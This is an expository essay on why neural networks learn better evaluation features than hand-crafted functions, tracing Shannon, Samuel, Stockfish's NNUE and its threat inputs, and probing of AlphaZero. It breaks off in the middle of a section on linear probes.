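# Why neural networks learn better features than hand-crafted evaluation functions, and where that fails in structured domains

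## Evaluation functions, features, and the argument for learning them

An evaluation function gives a position, state or input a score, and a program uses the scores to choose between actions. A chess program, for instance, can list its legal moves, score the position that each would lead to, and play the move with the highest score. It computes the score from features, such as the number of pawns on each side or whether a rook stands on an open file. For decades, people who knew the domain wrote these features by hand. Neural networks now learn features from data and often do better. The chess program Stockfish, for example, now uses a network in place of its handwritten evaluation.

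Learned features are usually said to be better than hand-crafted ones because a network can find features that nobody thought to write down. This explanation is true but incomplete. It implies that networks should do best where the structure is cleanest, but in several domains with exact rules they miss things that a person can state in one line.

### A score written by hand

The classic handwritten score comes from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, started from the fact that nobody can calculate chess to the end. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position and games of about 40 moves, there are some $10^{120}$ lines of play. A program has to stop looking ahead somewhere and estimate. Write $\Delta$ for White's count of something minus Black's. Shannon's score for a position $P$, seen from White's side, is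 then

$$f(P) = 200\,\Delta K + 9\,\Delta Q + 5\,\Delta R + 3\,(\Delta B + \Delta N) + \Delta P$$
$$\qquad - 0.5\,(\Delta D + \Delta S + \Delta I) + 0.1\,\Delta M + \dots$$

The first line measures material, and its letters stand for kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns, in that order. The 200 makes the loss of the king outweigh everything else. The second line measures position. $D$, $S$ and $I$ are the numbers of doubled, backward and isolated pawns, all of them weaknesses, and $M$ is mobility, the number of legal moves. Suppose White has an extra bishop, Black has two extra pawns, and White has one more isolated pawn but ten more legal moves. The score is $3 - 2 - 0.5 + 1 = 1.5$, so White is ahead by the equivalent of a pawn and a half.

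Shannon described the formula's 0.5 and 0.1 as his own rough estimates, listed a dozen or so further terms in an appendix (passed pawns, rooks on the seventh rank, pins), and granted that any chess principle has counterexamples. He also noted that the score is meaningless halfway through an exchange, when White has just taken a queen and Black is about to take one back. The program must first use game-tree search, which means looking ahead through possible moves, to reach a quiet position. Shannon gave Nim as an example of a simpler game with an exact evaluation function, but he thought chess would probably never have one.

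In *Feature Construction for Game Playing*, the computer scientist Paul Utgoff (2001) defined a feature as a function of a state's raw variables or of other features, so features can be built in layers. He also noted that an evaluation function's accuracy matters only where it affects the choice of move. Adding ten to every score, for example, does not change which moves the program chooses.

### Who writes the feature and who sets the weight

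In Shannon's formula, a person wrote the features and chose their weights. Choosing the weights is easier to automate, and Arthur Samuel of IBM did so in the 1950s with a checkers program that also scored positions by a weighted sum. Samuel (1959) wrote in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* that he gave the program the rules, a sense of direction, and a "redundant and incomplete" list of parameters without specifying their signs or weights. The list had 38 terms besides the piece count, and 16 of them were active at any time.

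Much of the learning happened in games that the program played against itself. One copy, Alpha, adjusted its weights after each move, while the other, Beta, kept its weights fixed for the whole game. Alpha compared the score it had given an earlier position with the score that look-ahead returned a little later. If the later score was higher, the earlier one had been too low, and the terms that had raised it gained weight. A term that repeatedly had the weakest correlation went to the bottom of a reserve list, and the term at the top replaced it. After 8 or 10 hours of machine time, the program could play better than Samuel.

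Samuel fixed the sign of the piece-advantage term himself rather than letting the program learn it, because with the sign reversed the program would learn to play better and better "give-away" checkers. He considered the sign part of the instructions that defined the task.

The features were still his, however, and eight years later they had become the obstacle. In the sequel, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel (1967) reported that this kind of learning was fast but soon reached a plateau, which he put down to the "man-generated list of parameters". He named five defects of the earlier program. He had made some progress on four, among them the assumption that terms simply add up, and none on the absence of a procedure for generating new parameters. Nor could he just ask better players. The experts he consulted were among the best in the world, and most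 of them could not put what they knew into words. (In 1965 the world champion, W. F. Hellman, won all four of his games by mail against the program.)

A neural network learns the features as well as how to weight them. Each hidden unit, located between the network's inputs and its output, forms a weighted sum of its own inputs, adds an offset, and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. Later parts of the network use the unit's output as a feature. Training sets the weights inside the unit, and those weights define the feature. A feature is learned only if training sets its definition, so a term on Samuel's list stays hand-crafted however long the program tunes its weight. Samuel knew of the alternative, which he called the neural-net approach. He thought it would lead to general-purpose learning machines, but he set it aside because the networks that anyone could then build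 or simulate were far too small.

### Two bishops

A small chess example lets us work out by hand how much error a missing feature causes. In *Chess Life* in 1999, the chess master Larry Kaufman estimated the values of the pieces from nearly 300,000 games between strong players. He estimated that a bishop is worth 3¼ pawns and that owning both bishops adds another half pawn. One reason he gave for this bonus is that the two bishops travel on squares of opposite colours and so never duplicate each other's work. If these averages are exactly right, 0, 1 or 2 bishops are worth 0, 3.25 or 7.0 pawns.

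Suppose a program has a single feature, the number of bishops $b$, and scores a position as $\alpha b + \beta$. The straight lines of this form are its hypothesis class, the set of functions that training chooses from. Training also needs a loss, the number it reduces, which defines how good a function is. With the sum of squared errors as the loss, the best line is $3.5b - 0.083$, which misses the three true values by 0.083, 0.167 and 0.083.

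More data will not help, because the three points do not lie on a line. Changing the loss only changes how the error is distributed. Minimising the sum of the absolute errors gives the line $3.5b$, which is exact for zero and two bishops but off by a quarter of a pawn for one bishop. Minimising the largest error gives $3.5b - 0.125$, which is off by an eighth of a pawn in all three cases.

Now add one hidden unit. The function

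$$3.25\,b + 0.5\,\max(0,\; b-1)$$

fits all three values exactly. The unit $\max(0, b-1)$ outputs 0 for no bishops or one, and 1 for two. It is the bishop pair, as a feature. A person could equally well have written it by hand, as Kaufman in effect did, and tuned weights would then reach the same perfect fit. Learning matters when the feature is not on anybody's list.

To see how training could arrive at it, write the unit as $h = \max(0, wb + c)$ and the score as $3.25b + vh$, and start from $w = 1$, $c = -0.5$ and $v = 0.2$. With two bishops the unit outputs 1.5 and the score is 6.8, which is 0.2 too low. Gradient descent works out how the loss would change if each adjustable number rose slightly, then moves that number a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Taking half the squared error as the loss, the three slopes are

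- for $v$: error × output of the unit $= -0.2 \times 1.5 = -0.3$
- for $w$: error × $v$ × $b = -0.2 \times 0.2 \times 2 = -0.08$
- for $c$: error × $v = -0.2 \times 0.2 = -0.04$

A step of size 0.1 raises $v$ to 0.23, $w$ to 1.008 and $c$ to −0.496, and the score for two bishops rises to about 6.85. Samuel's program could make the kind of change seen in $v$, which reweights an existing feature, but the changes in $w$ and $c$ alter what the unit measures. The one-bishop example's score of 3.35 is too high, so it pushes the parameters in the opposite direction. Over many steps, training on both examples moves the unit towards outputting zero for one bishop and contributing half a pawn for two.

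If training starts instead from $c = -3$, the unit outputs 0 for every possible number of bishops, all three slopes are zero, and training never changes the unit. Gradient descent therefore doesn't reach the exact function, even though it is in the hypothesis class.

A different problem arises if the training data contain no positions with two bishops. The unit then outputs 0 on every example, so $3.25b + v\max(0, b-1)$ fits the data as well with $v = -40$ as with $v = 0.5$ or any other value. The choice of $v$ then depends on the prior, also called the inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one function to another that fits the data equally well. A common prior is a slight penalty on large weights, which sets $v$ to zero, so the program values two bishops at 6.5, half a pawn too low. With no penalty, $v$ keeps its starting value, so the starting values are also a kind of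 prior. A chess player who wrote the feature and its weight by hand would have got this right with no examples, by using information from outside the data.

### Five conditions

The argument for learned features can now be put more exactly. Training should give a better evaluation function than a handwritten one if

1. the hypothesis class contains a better function;
2. training can find it;
3. the loss rewards it;
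4. data and prior settle it on the inputs that matter;
5. it is cheap enough to compute.

The straight line failed the first condition, the unit that started at $c = -3$ failed the second, and the data without bishop pairs failed the fourth. Samuel's reversed sign would have violated the third, because the program would have trained smoothly but learned to play the wrong game. The fifth matters most when a program searches under a time limit, since a slower evaluation function lets it examine fewer positions. Chess, backgammon, Go, Nim, image recognition, tabular data, graph problems, planning and the formal theory of learning each test one or more of the five conditions. Where learned features do worse than hand-crafted ones, at least one condition should have failed, and it should be possible to identify which.

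The universal approximation theorem, which people sometimes offer as a much shorter argument, establishes only the first condition, and the network it requires may be far too big to build. Roughly, the theorem is that a network with a single hidden layer and enough units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as desired. A lookup table is just as universal. Shannon considered one for chess, a "dictionary" with the right move for every position, but dropped the idea because it would need roughly $10^{43}$ entries. A table of evaluations also cannot evaluate a position that was missing from its data.

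The number of features needed can vary widely, as Utgoff's figures for tic-tac-toe show. The game has 5,477 possible positions. With a single layer of features, each a conjunction of facts about the squares, one method needed 2,779 features, hardly an improvement on a table of every position. Six layers, in which later features use earlier ones, needed 1,064. With units that compare a weighted sum to a threshold, only 138 were needed to classify every position as a win, draw or loss. All three schemes can represent any function of a tic-tac-toe board, but the largest is about twenty times the size of the smallest.

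Utgoff worried mainly about the second condition. Gradient descent can settle on a feature definition that any small change would make worse, even though a quite different definition would be better. His example was Othello, where restricting the opponent's legal moves is an advantage. Programs that learned only from results found features somewhat correlated with the number of available moves, but they did not find the legal moves themselves or the bracketed lines of discs that make a move legal. He concluded that it was unrealistic to expect a program to learn many layers of features from outcomes alone. Deep networks have since overturned much of that pessimism because of better training, more data and more computation, not because of any change in the approximation theorem.

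The universal approximation theorem also doesn't help in choosing a prior, which every network needs. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026), a review of 186 papers, explains that by the no-free-lunch theorem, no learning algorithm can beat all others on all possible tasks unless it assumes something about where the data come from. Even small design choices carry such assumptions. For *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained more than 6,000 small language models, varying the nonlinear functions inside them. Of two standard choices, the function $\max(0, x)$ from the bishop example did better on mathematics, and a smoother relative of it did better on natural language and code. Both satisfy the universal approximation theorem, so the theorem cannot explain the difference. When the researchers fitted the shape of the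 functions to a dataset and then trained new models with those shapes frozen, results improved on all seven datasets, although only 128 numbers were carried over to the new models. Shapes fitted to mathematics did worse than the standard ones on language and code. These models had at most 120 million parameters, and it is not yet known whether the gains persist in much larger ones.

### "The Bitter Lesson" and a reply

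The best-known general argument for learning is Rich Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit computation win in the end, by a large margin. He described the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers build their knowledge of the domain into a system, which helps at first and is satisfying, but progress then flattens out, and a breakthrough eventually comes from people who scaled up search and learning instead. The main reason is that computation keeps getting cheaper and a researcher's time does not. Samuel's plateau fits this pattern very well, although Sutton does not mention it.

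Sutton's essay is weaker evidence for learned features than its reputation suggests, though. It counts both search and learning as general methods, and its chess example is almost entirely about search. The machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 won by looking very far ahead, and Sutton himself says that learning played no big role in it. In his vision example, he writes that modern networks use "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances", but people built those notions in.

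The roboticist Rodney Brooks focused on this a week later in *A Better Lesson*, which is still the strongest published reply. Convolution applies the same small filter all over an image, so that an object can appear anywhere in the frame. Brooks pointed out that human designers built this into the network, and that making a network learn it from data would increase the computation needed for training by many orders of magnitude. People also choose the architecture and the training regime, collect the data and write the labels. On his account, the human work has moved elsewhere, and a fair comparison has to count all of it. In terms of the five conditions, people still supply much of the prior and much of what makes training succeed. Brooks also predicted that slowing progress in chips would make the whole approach impractical, but that prediction has held up poorly.

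Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, extends the objection to language models, which in her view work because of the scale of human data and not just of computation. She distinguishes a "hard" reading of Sutton, that scale is all you need, from a "soft" one, that approaches relying on human knowledge have historically lost to approaches relying on computation. Brooks's reply seriously weakens the hard reading but leaves the soft one mostly intact, as a claim about which kinds of hand-engineering lost.

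Symmetry is a good test of Sutton's argument because he lists symmetries among the things researchers should not build in. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compares networks on a benchmark of interacting rigid bodies. Some were equivariant, meaning that a transformation of the input, such as a rotation, transforms the output to match. The others had to learn this from data. Training the ordinary networks on transformed copies of the examples closed the gap in data efficiency, given enough passes through the data. But the equivariant networks performed better at every computing budget tested, so on this one benchmark the built-in knowledge still helped as computation grew over that range. Physicists report more extreme cases. In remarks collected by Michael Nielsen, Kyle Cranmer calls some problems in lattice field theory nearly hopeless for deep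 learning until someone builds the symmetries in.

Human knowledge can help or hinder a learner, depending largely on which functions it excludes. Building in a symmetry that holds removes only wrong functions from the hypothesis class, whereas Samuel's list of parameters also removed good ones that no amount of self-play could recover.

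## Chess: a neural network replaces Stockfish's handwritten evaluation

Stockfish is the strongest chess program in the world. Until August 2020 it scored positions much as Shannon had proposed, though with far more terms. Experts wrote the terms, and volunteers tuned them by playing huge numbers of test games on Fishtest, a shared network of computers. The developers then replaced the handwritten evaluation with a small neural network and kept the game-tree search. This allows an unusually clean comparison between handwritten and learned features, because the program, the hardware and the search usually differ as well.

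### Learned evaluations before 2020

Long before Stockfish adopted a neural network, *Learning To Play the Game of Chess* (Thrun, 1994) described NeuroChess, a network that learned to evaluate positions from the results of games. The target for a game's final position was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. For every earlier position, the target was 0.98 times the network's own score two half-moves (one turn by each player) later, so the results gradually affected the scores of earlier positions. NeuroChess won 316 of its 2,400 games, about 13%, against GNU-Chess, a free program with a handwritten evaluation. Both programs used the same search to the same depth. The network even had GNU-Chess's own features as inputs, so it only had to learn how to combine them.

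Two of the five conditions failed here, those on data and computing time. NeuroChess learned partly from grandmaster games, and grandmasters move the queen to the centre of the board only when it is safe there, so a central queen was correlated with winning in the data. NeuroChess learned that correlation and brought its queen out in the first three moves, when a competent opponent can chase it around. More self-play (games that the program plays against itself) fixed this but made training far slower. Thrun also estimated that a large network took about a hundred times as long to compute as an optimised linear evaluation like GNU-Chess's, and a chess program can always use that time to search deeper instead.

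Thrun also thought that the raw board was a poor input for a network, because moving one piece by one square can turn a win into a loss, and networks are better at fitting smooth functions. AlphaZero, which DeepMind built in the late 2010s, showed that a deep network could cope with raw boards after enough self-play. In 1,000 games against Stockfish it won 155 and lost 6, according to *Learning Chess With Language Models and Transformers* (2022). Counting a draw as half a point, AlphaZero scored 57.45%. On the Elo scale, which chess uses for ratings, a player rated $d$ points above an opponent has an expected score of

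$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

so AlphaZero's result corresponds to a lead of about 52 points. This was a win over a handwritten evaluation, since Stockfish had no network at the time, as Sadmine, Husna and Müller, in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, point out. But AlphaZero also used a different kind of search and different hardware, and people still argue about whether Stockfish would have done better on a stronger machine. The match can't show how much of the lead came from the evaluation.

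Its open-source successor, Leela Chess Zero, has a similar design and shows how much slower a neural network's evaluation is. Leela evaluated about 40,000 positions a second, and Stockfish with its handwritten evaluation about 100 million, according to cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021). Leela also needed a top graphics card to run at an acceptable speed. Yet the two programs were almost equally strong. In a 600-game tournament reported in summer 2020 in Copeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*, Leela finished three points above an even score and Stockfish 11 three points below it, a difference well within chance. Each position Leela evaluated therefore contributed about as much to playing strength as 2,500 evaluated by Stockfish, at least with the search each program used. A network that kept even part of that accuracy at close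 to Stockfish's speed would beat both.

### How NNUE works

The design that managed this came from shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Yu Nasu introduced it in 2018 as NNUE, for "efficiently updatable neural network", and Hisayori Noda built it into Stockfish in 2019 as a proof of concept. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Stockfish NNUE* describes the layout of the version Stockfish adopted.

Each input is 1 if a particular fact about one king and one other piece is true, such as "White's king is on e1 and there is a white knight on g1", and 0 otherwise. The network has two halves, one for each king. Each half has an input for every combination of its king's square, another piece's square, and that piece's kind (five types in two colours, excluding kings). One unused input per king square, left over from shogi, brings the total to $64 \times (64 \times 10 + 1) = 41{,}024$ inputs per half. At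 most 30 of these can be 1 at any time, because the board holds at most 30 pieces other than the kings.

Each input $i$ has a column $w_i$ of 256 weights, which training sets. The first layer adds up the columns of the inputs that are 1, together with a column of offsets $b$:

$$a = b + \sum_{i\ \text{active}} w_i$$

Now White plays the knight from g1 to f3. In each half, one input switches off and another switches on, and everything else in the sum stays the same. So the program doesn't need to compute the sum again. It takes the old one and corrects it:

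$$a' = a - w_{\text{knight on g1}} + w_{\text{knight on f3}}$$

A capture takes one more subtraction. A king move takes more computation because every input in that king's half includes the king's old square, so the program has to add up that half from scratch.

The program then clips the 256 numbers in each half to the range from 0 to 127 and joins the two halves, starting with the half for the side whose turn it is. The resulting 512 numbers pass through two layers of 32 units each and then a single output, which is the score. The 256 clipped sums are learned features, as the previous section defines them. Training determines what each one measures by setting a value for every kind of piece on every square, given where the king is.

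The cost of scoring the position after the knight move is easy to count.

| Part of the calculation | Operations |
|---|---|
| First layer, multiplying out all the inputs | $2 \times 41{,}024 \times 256 = 21{,}004{,}288$ |
| First layer, adding only the 30 active columns in each half | $2 \times 30 \times 256 = 15{,}360$ |
| First layer, correcting the old sum | $2 \times 2 \times 256 = 1{,}024$ |
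| All later layers | $512 \times 32 + 32 \times 32 + 32 = 17{,}440$ |

With the correction, the total is 18,464 operations, about a thousandth of what the full multiplication would take. Most of the saving comes from skipping the zeros, not from the updating that NNUE is named for. A program that skipped the zeros but added up all 30 columns each time would need 32,800 operations, less than twice as many. In *Alternatives to King-Pawn, King-All NNUE encoding*, a 2021 discussion among chess programmers, Grant recalled that updating had sped up his own program by only about 10% overall.

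The network has about 10.5 million weights, and all but 17,440 of them are in the first layer, where each position uses only a few columns. It can therefore store a lot about particular arrangements of pieces while doing very little arithmetic. It uses small integers instead of fractions throughout, because an ordinary processor can handle many of them at once. As a result, an ordinary computer could run the program without a graphics card. Speed depends heavily on the machine, but on cp4space's figures, which are for powerful hardware, it evaluated about 50 million positions a second, half as many as before and over a thousand times as many as Leela. Later versions grew mostly in the first layer, which needs little computation. Stockfish's *nnue architecture* sets that layer at 3,072 outputs in one such version, up from 256 in each half, while the next layer has shrunk from 32 units to 15.

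### Where the labels come from

A network like this learns from positions paired with scores. At first, the scores were Stockfish's own evaluations of millions of positions after a game-tree search of moderate depth. Suppose a pawn can reach the last rank by force in six half-moves. The handwritten evaluation counts it as a pawn, perhaps with a bonus for being far advanced, but a search of eight half-moves finds the new queen and returns a score that includes it. The network is trained to predict that score from the position alone, without searching. *Chess AI* (2021) therefore describes NNUE as a "search depth multiplier". When the program's search reaches the end of a line, the network's score stands in for searching several half-moves further.

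Samuel's checkers program used the same signal to adjust the weights of terms he had written, while NNUE also used it to learn the terms themselves.

The first networks were trained on scores from searches that used Stockfish's handwritten evaluation, so they learned human chess knowledge indirectly. Stockfish still played better with a network than with the handwritten evaluation. This is good evidence that a network can hold more useful knowledge than a list of handwritten terms while running fast enough for the search, but it doesn't show that a network could have learned that knowledge without a human source.

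The Stockfish team later stopped using handwritten scores as training labels. For Stockfish 14, in July 2021, the Leela team provided billions of positions, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. For version 19, the Stockfish team rescored all of its hundreds of billions of training positions with a strong Leela network. Because Leela learned from self-play, these new scores don't depend on a handwritten evaluation. Leela's network is too slow to score every position in a fast search, but it can score each training position once, in advance, and Stockfish's small network then learns to approximate those scores.

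Choosing the training positions is still a matter of judgment. *Study of the Proper NNUE Dataset* (2024) found only vague advice on building a good training set, with no implementation details and no explanation of why the recommended techniques work. Brooks's complaint that human effort in machine learning has moved elsewhere applies here too, since some of the effort that used to go into writing evaluation terms now goes into data.

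### Two hundred and fifty points, or two

Stockfish's developers announced the merge on 6 August 2020, along with two tests of the network against the handwritten evaluation. In 60,000 games at 10 seconds per side plus a tenth of a second per move, the version with the network won 24,193 and lost 8,543, for a score of 63% and a gain of 92.8 ± 2.1 Elo. In 40,000 games with twice the time and eight processor threads, the gain was 89.5 ± 2.0 Elo. Both sides played against the clock, so these gains already reflect the fact that the network version searches half as many positions. Copeland estimated that a gain of 100 points ordinarily takes about two years.

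Stockfish kept its handwritten evaluation at first. Within the month, the developers made the program a hybrid in which the network scored positions where material was fairly balanced and the old code scored the rest. This sped the program up by as much as 10% and gained about 20 more Elo. When one side is a queen ahead, a rough score is usually good enough, and the time is better spent searching.

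In August 2023 the developers deleted the old code, which by then made up about a quarter of the program. Their explanation, archived as Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*, includes three tests of 100,000 games each. Without the code, Stockfish lost 2.35 ± 1.1, 1.74 ± 1.0 and 1.70 ± 0.9 Elo. Yet by that time the handwritten evaluation was about 250 Elo weaker than the network. Both figures are right, because they answer different questions. Write $S$ for the strength of the program with a given evaluation. Then, roughly,

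$$S(\text{network}) - S(\text{handwritten}) = 250$$
$$S(\text{network and handwritten}) - S(\text{network}) = 2$$

The figure of 250 comes from comparing two complete replacements. The figure of 2 comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to measure what it contributed. The component removed was the old handwritten code, which the hybrid called only when a large difference in material had nearly decided the game, and its only advantage there was speed. The developers thought the handwritten terms were probably the best of their kind, and the ablation alone doesn't show otherwise.

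The gap of 250 also reflects three years of work on the network and none on the handwritten evaluation. It had been about 90 in 2020. The developers then froze the handwritten evaluation while they improved the network through several designs and much larger sets of training data. Nobody knows how much the old evaluation would have improved with the same attention, although Samuel's plateau and the slow progress before 2020 both suggest not very much.

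The switch to a neural network explains only part of Stockfish's improvement. *PAWN* (2026) rates the first version at 2747 and version 18 at 3692. Better search, better tuning and several generations of networks all contributed to this 945-point rise.

### The wrong bishop

The network made some of its mistakes in positions that a beginner's book explains. Suppose White has a king, a light-squared bishop and a pawn on the h-file, and Black has only a king. White is ahead by about four pawns in Shannon's count, but the pawn has to promote on h8, a dark square. If Black's king reaches that corner, the bishop can never drive it out, and the game is a draw. Chess players call this the wrong-coloured bishop, and they can state the rule in one line. The defender draws by reaching the corner if the pawn is on the edge of the board and the bishop does not control the promotion square.

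The network did not recognise these draws. In a patch archived as Next Chess Move's *Use classical eval for Bishop vs Pawns*, a developer called it "incapable" of doing so. The patch made Stockfish use the handwritten evaluation instead in all endings with a bishop and pawns against pawns. In 159,056 test games, the patched version won 29,799 and lost 29,378, which works out at a gain of about one Elo point.

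An average difference of one point over many games is very small, but it hides the problem. A game-tree search selects the positions with the highest scores, so it tends to favour positions that the evaluation overrates. In a winning position, Stockfish could trade pieces until it reached one of these draws. The patch was meant to prevent this, and it mattered most to people who used the program to analyse endings.

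It is less clear which of the five conditions had failed. The inputs specify the square of every piece, so the network had the information it needed. The developer gave no cause, but a likely one is that such positions were so rare in the training data that errors on them added almost nothing to the loss. Handwritten evaluations also had gaps, and in 2019 a contributor had to add a special rule for two knights against a pawn. But a developer can fill such a gap in handwritten code with a few lines, whereas fixing a network's error requires changing the data and retraining, or bypassing the network as this patch did. By 2023, Stockfish used the old code only in positions with lopsided material, so the developers had evidently found they could do without the exception.

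Endings allow a more systematic check, because exact tables exist for every position with up to seven pieces. Sadmine and colleagues compared Stockfish 15.1 and Leela with these tables in positions with three, four and five pieces. They counted a mistake whenever a program's preferred move, without search, turned a win into a draw or loss or a draw into a loss. Stockfish made mistakes in 1.47% of the winning positions and 1.67% of the drawn ones, and Leela in 1.32% and 1.07%. The rates were much higher in some endings, such as drawn positions with a queen against a rook, where Stockfish's was 9.6% and Leela's 4.6%. Searching 400 positions removed a large part of the errors in the four sets of endings where the researchers tried it.

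These rates are probably a poor measure of Stockfish's network in particular. Stockfish ran with its rating limited to 2850, which deliberately weakens its play. Version 15.1 was also still a hybrid, so some of the scores in lopsided endings may have come from the handwritten code. Still, neither program had learned exact play in positions with four pieces, even though exact play is completely known.

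### People choose the inputs again

When the developers deleted the old evaluation, they noted that they had once hoped to find new inputs for the network in it, but that nothing had come of the idea. Two years later, on 12 November 2025, they added what they call threat inputs, described in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949* (2025). Each represents a pair of pieces on particular squares where the first attacks the square of the second, for example "a white rook on a1 attacks a black queen on a8".

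The old inputs already determined every threat on the board, so the new ones add no information. They make it cheaper to use. To see how, let $r$ be 1 if there is a white rook on a1, let $q$ be 1 if there is a black queen on a8, and let $n$ be the number of pieces between them. Then a single hidden unit,

$$\max(0,\; r + q - n - 1)$$

outputs 1 when the rook attacks the queen and 0 in every other case. The trouble is the number of such units. A rook attacks up to 14 squares from each of the 64 squares, and the target can be any of ten kinds of piece. Even leaving out the squares where pawns cannot stand, White's rooks alone give more than 8,000 combinations, and the whole first layer had about 3,000 outputs for everything that matters in chess. A bigger network could find the threats itself, but Stockfish would then search too slowly. The first of the five conditions therefore failed only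 because of the fifth: the hypothesis class that Stockfish could afford did not contain the better function.

In the tests before the change, the new version won 16,956 games and lost 16,591 at a short time control, a gain of about 2 Elo. The gain was about 4 Elo at a long time control and about 7 at a very long one. Gains calculated from the scores are rough and tend to be too high, because Fishtest stops a test as soon as the evidence is strong enough. A separate estimate on ARM processors, the kind in phones and many laptops, was 13.9 Elo. The larger gains at longer time controls would make sense if the new network is more accurate but slower, since searching fewer positions hurts a program less when it has more time.

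Stockfish 18 was the first public release with the threat inputs. The Stockfish team reported a gain of up to 46 Elo over version 17, but the threat inputs account for only part of it, because the release also included changes to the search and more than 100 billion positions of Leela data.

The developers kept editing the list of inputs. In February 2026 they removed the inputs for attacks on a king, which saved 13 megabytes, and Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260204-1726* (2026) shows no measurable loss of strength in about 80,000 games. In April they added inputs for pawns that block other pawns, and Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260402-1832* (2026) shows gains of one or two Elo. Samuel's program replaced weak terms with others from a reserve list. Stockfish's developers do much the same, but they invent the candidates as they go and judge them by match results.

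### Speed against accuracy

A change of training method in August 2026 shows the trade-off between evaluation quality and speed almost in isolation. The new method produced a network that computes fewer zeros, which made it slower, because Stockfish can skip zeros. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620* (2026) reports that this network failed its test at a short time control, losing by a small margin over 376,800 games. When the developers repeated the test with a limit on positions instead of seconds, so that speed didn't matter, the network passed easily, about 3 or 4 Elo points ahead. It also won by one or two points on the ordinary clock at the two longest time controls. The developers adopted it, though which of the two networks is better depends on how long the program has to think.

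Stockfish 16.1, the first release without any handwritten evaluation, included a second, smaller network for positions that were easily decided. The handwritten code had last been used for these positions because it was fast, and the small network replaced it for the same reason. The developers removed the small network in May 2026. By then the main network had threat inputs and the small one did not, and they suspected that its less accurate scores weakened the program almost as much as its speed helped. Removing it still failed the tests, losing about 3 Elo at a short time control and half an Elo point at a very long one, as Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260504-0632* (2026) shows, but the developers accepted the loss to simplify the code. In one test game, the older version misjudged a fortress, a defensive position that the stronger side cannot break down however much material it has.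 This was apparently because the difference in material sent every position to the small network.

The extra computation also explains why Stockfish took five years to adopt inputs for pairs of pawns. In the 2021 discussion that Grant started, several programmers argued that Stockfish's inputs put too much emphasis on the king, which matters more in shogi, and too little on the pawns. One of Stockfish's developers, Tomasz Sobczyk, had already tried 208,896 inputs for pairs of nearby pawns. He thought they might gain 10 to 15 Elo if both versions searched the same number of positions, but not enough to make up for the extra computation. In September 2026 the Stockfish team released version 19 with "new pawn-pair features" and reported a gain of up to 44 Elo over version 18. This figure is again for the whole release, and how much of it comes from the pawn pairs is unknown. By then the developers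 had also made the first layer faster to update and dropped threat inputs that turned out to be redundant.

### Are threat inputs hand-crafted?

Accounts of NNUE often omit that a person chooses the network's inputs. Lombardo (2024) writes in the abstract of *Feature set analysis for chess NNUE networks* that these networks displaced handwritten evaluations "without the need of human knowledge", although the thesis is about which inputs to give them. According to *Features*, part of the documentation for Stockfish's training program, the user must name a set of inputs before training can start.

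Training sets the weights of a threat input, but the input itself is hand-crafted in the same sense as Samuel's terms. Someone chose to give attacks between pieces their own inputs and wrote the code that finds them.

Threat inputs, however, are less restrictive than Samuel's terms. His program could judge a position only by the terms on his list, whereas Stockfish's network still receives the location of every piece. If all the weights on the threat inputs were zero, the network would be the same as before, so the new inputs can only enlarge the hypothesis class. The value of a threat is also learned, unlike Kaufman's fixed bonus for the bishop pair. Each threat input has a whole column of weights, and the later layers combine it with the rest of the position, so an attack on a queen may count for a lot in one position and nothing in another. The network still learns the features that determine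 the score, but some of them now start from a concept that a person supplied.

Leela's network takes raw board positions, without threat inputs, and it is good enough that Stockfish's developers use its scores as training labels. So a network can evaluate chess well without being given threats. Stockfish's network needs threat inputs because it has to score millions of positions a second, and a few lines of code can find an attack with much less computation than learned units would need.

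## Chess: what the networks have been found to represent

Match results show that learned evaluations beat handwritten ones, but not what the learned features are. A strong network might compute refined versions of what chess books teach, or something that no player would recognise. Researchers have tried to find out by examining the internals of networks, mostly AlphaZero's and Leela's.

### How a linear probe works

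For any position, each hidden unit in a layer outputs a number, called its activation. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a layer's activations that researchers fit to predict a concept, meaning a quantity that a person has defined, such as the material balance. The network itself stays fixed. If $z$ is the list of activations, the probe's prediction is $\hat c = w \cdot z + b$. Researchers score it on positions that they kept out of the fitting, usually by

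$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (c - \hat c)^2}{\sum (c - \bar c)^2}$$

where $c$ is the true value of the concept and $\bar c$ its average. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always predicts the average scores 0.

The bishop example from the first section shows why a probe needs a control. Let $c$ be 1 if a side has both bishops and 0 otherwise, and take three positions in which the number of bishops $b$ is 0, 1 and 2. The best straight-line fit to $c$ is $b/2 - 1/6$, which has an $r^2$ of 0.75 before the network computes anything. The hidden unit $\max(0, b-1)$ matches $c$ exactly and raises $r^2$ to 1, so it adds only 0.25 to what the input alone provides.

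The number of bishops already determines whether a side has the pair, so the unit only makes that information available to a linear rule. Likewise, when a probe does better on a deeper layer than on the raw board, the improvement means only that the layer has made information already on the board easier for a linear rule to use.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues fitted probes to all 20 layers of AlphaZero's network, at many points during a million training steps. They probed for the components of Stockfish 8's handwritten evaluation and for 116 functions of their own, covering concepts such as forks, pins and pawn structure. Each layer has 16,384 activations, so they penalised large weights to keep the probe from computing the concept itself. They took the positions from human games, although AlphaZero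 had learned only from self-play. The 2022 journal version gives three controls: the raw input, a network with random weights, and random labels.

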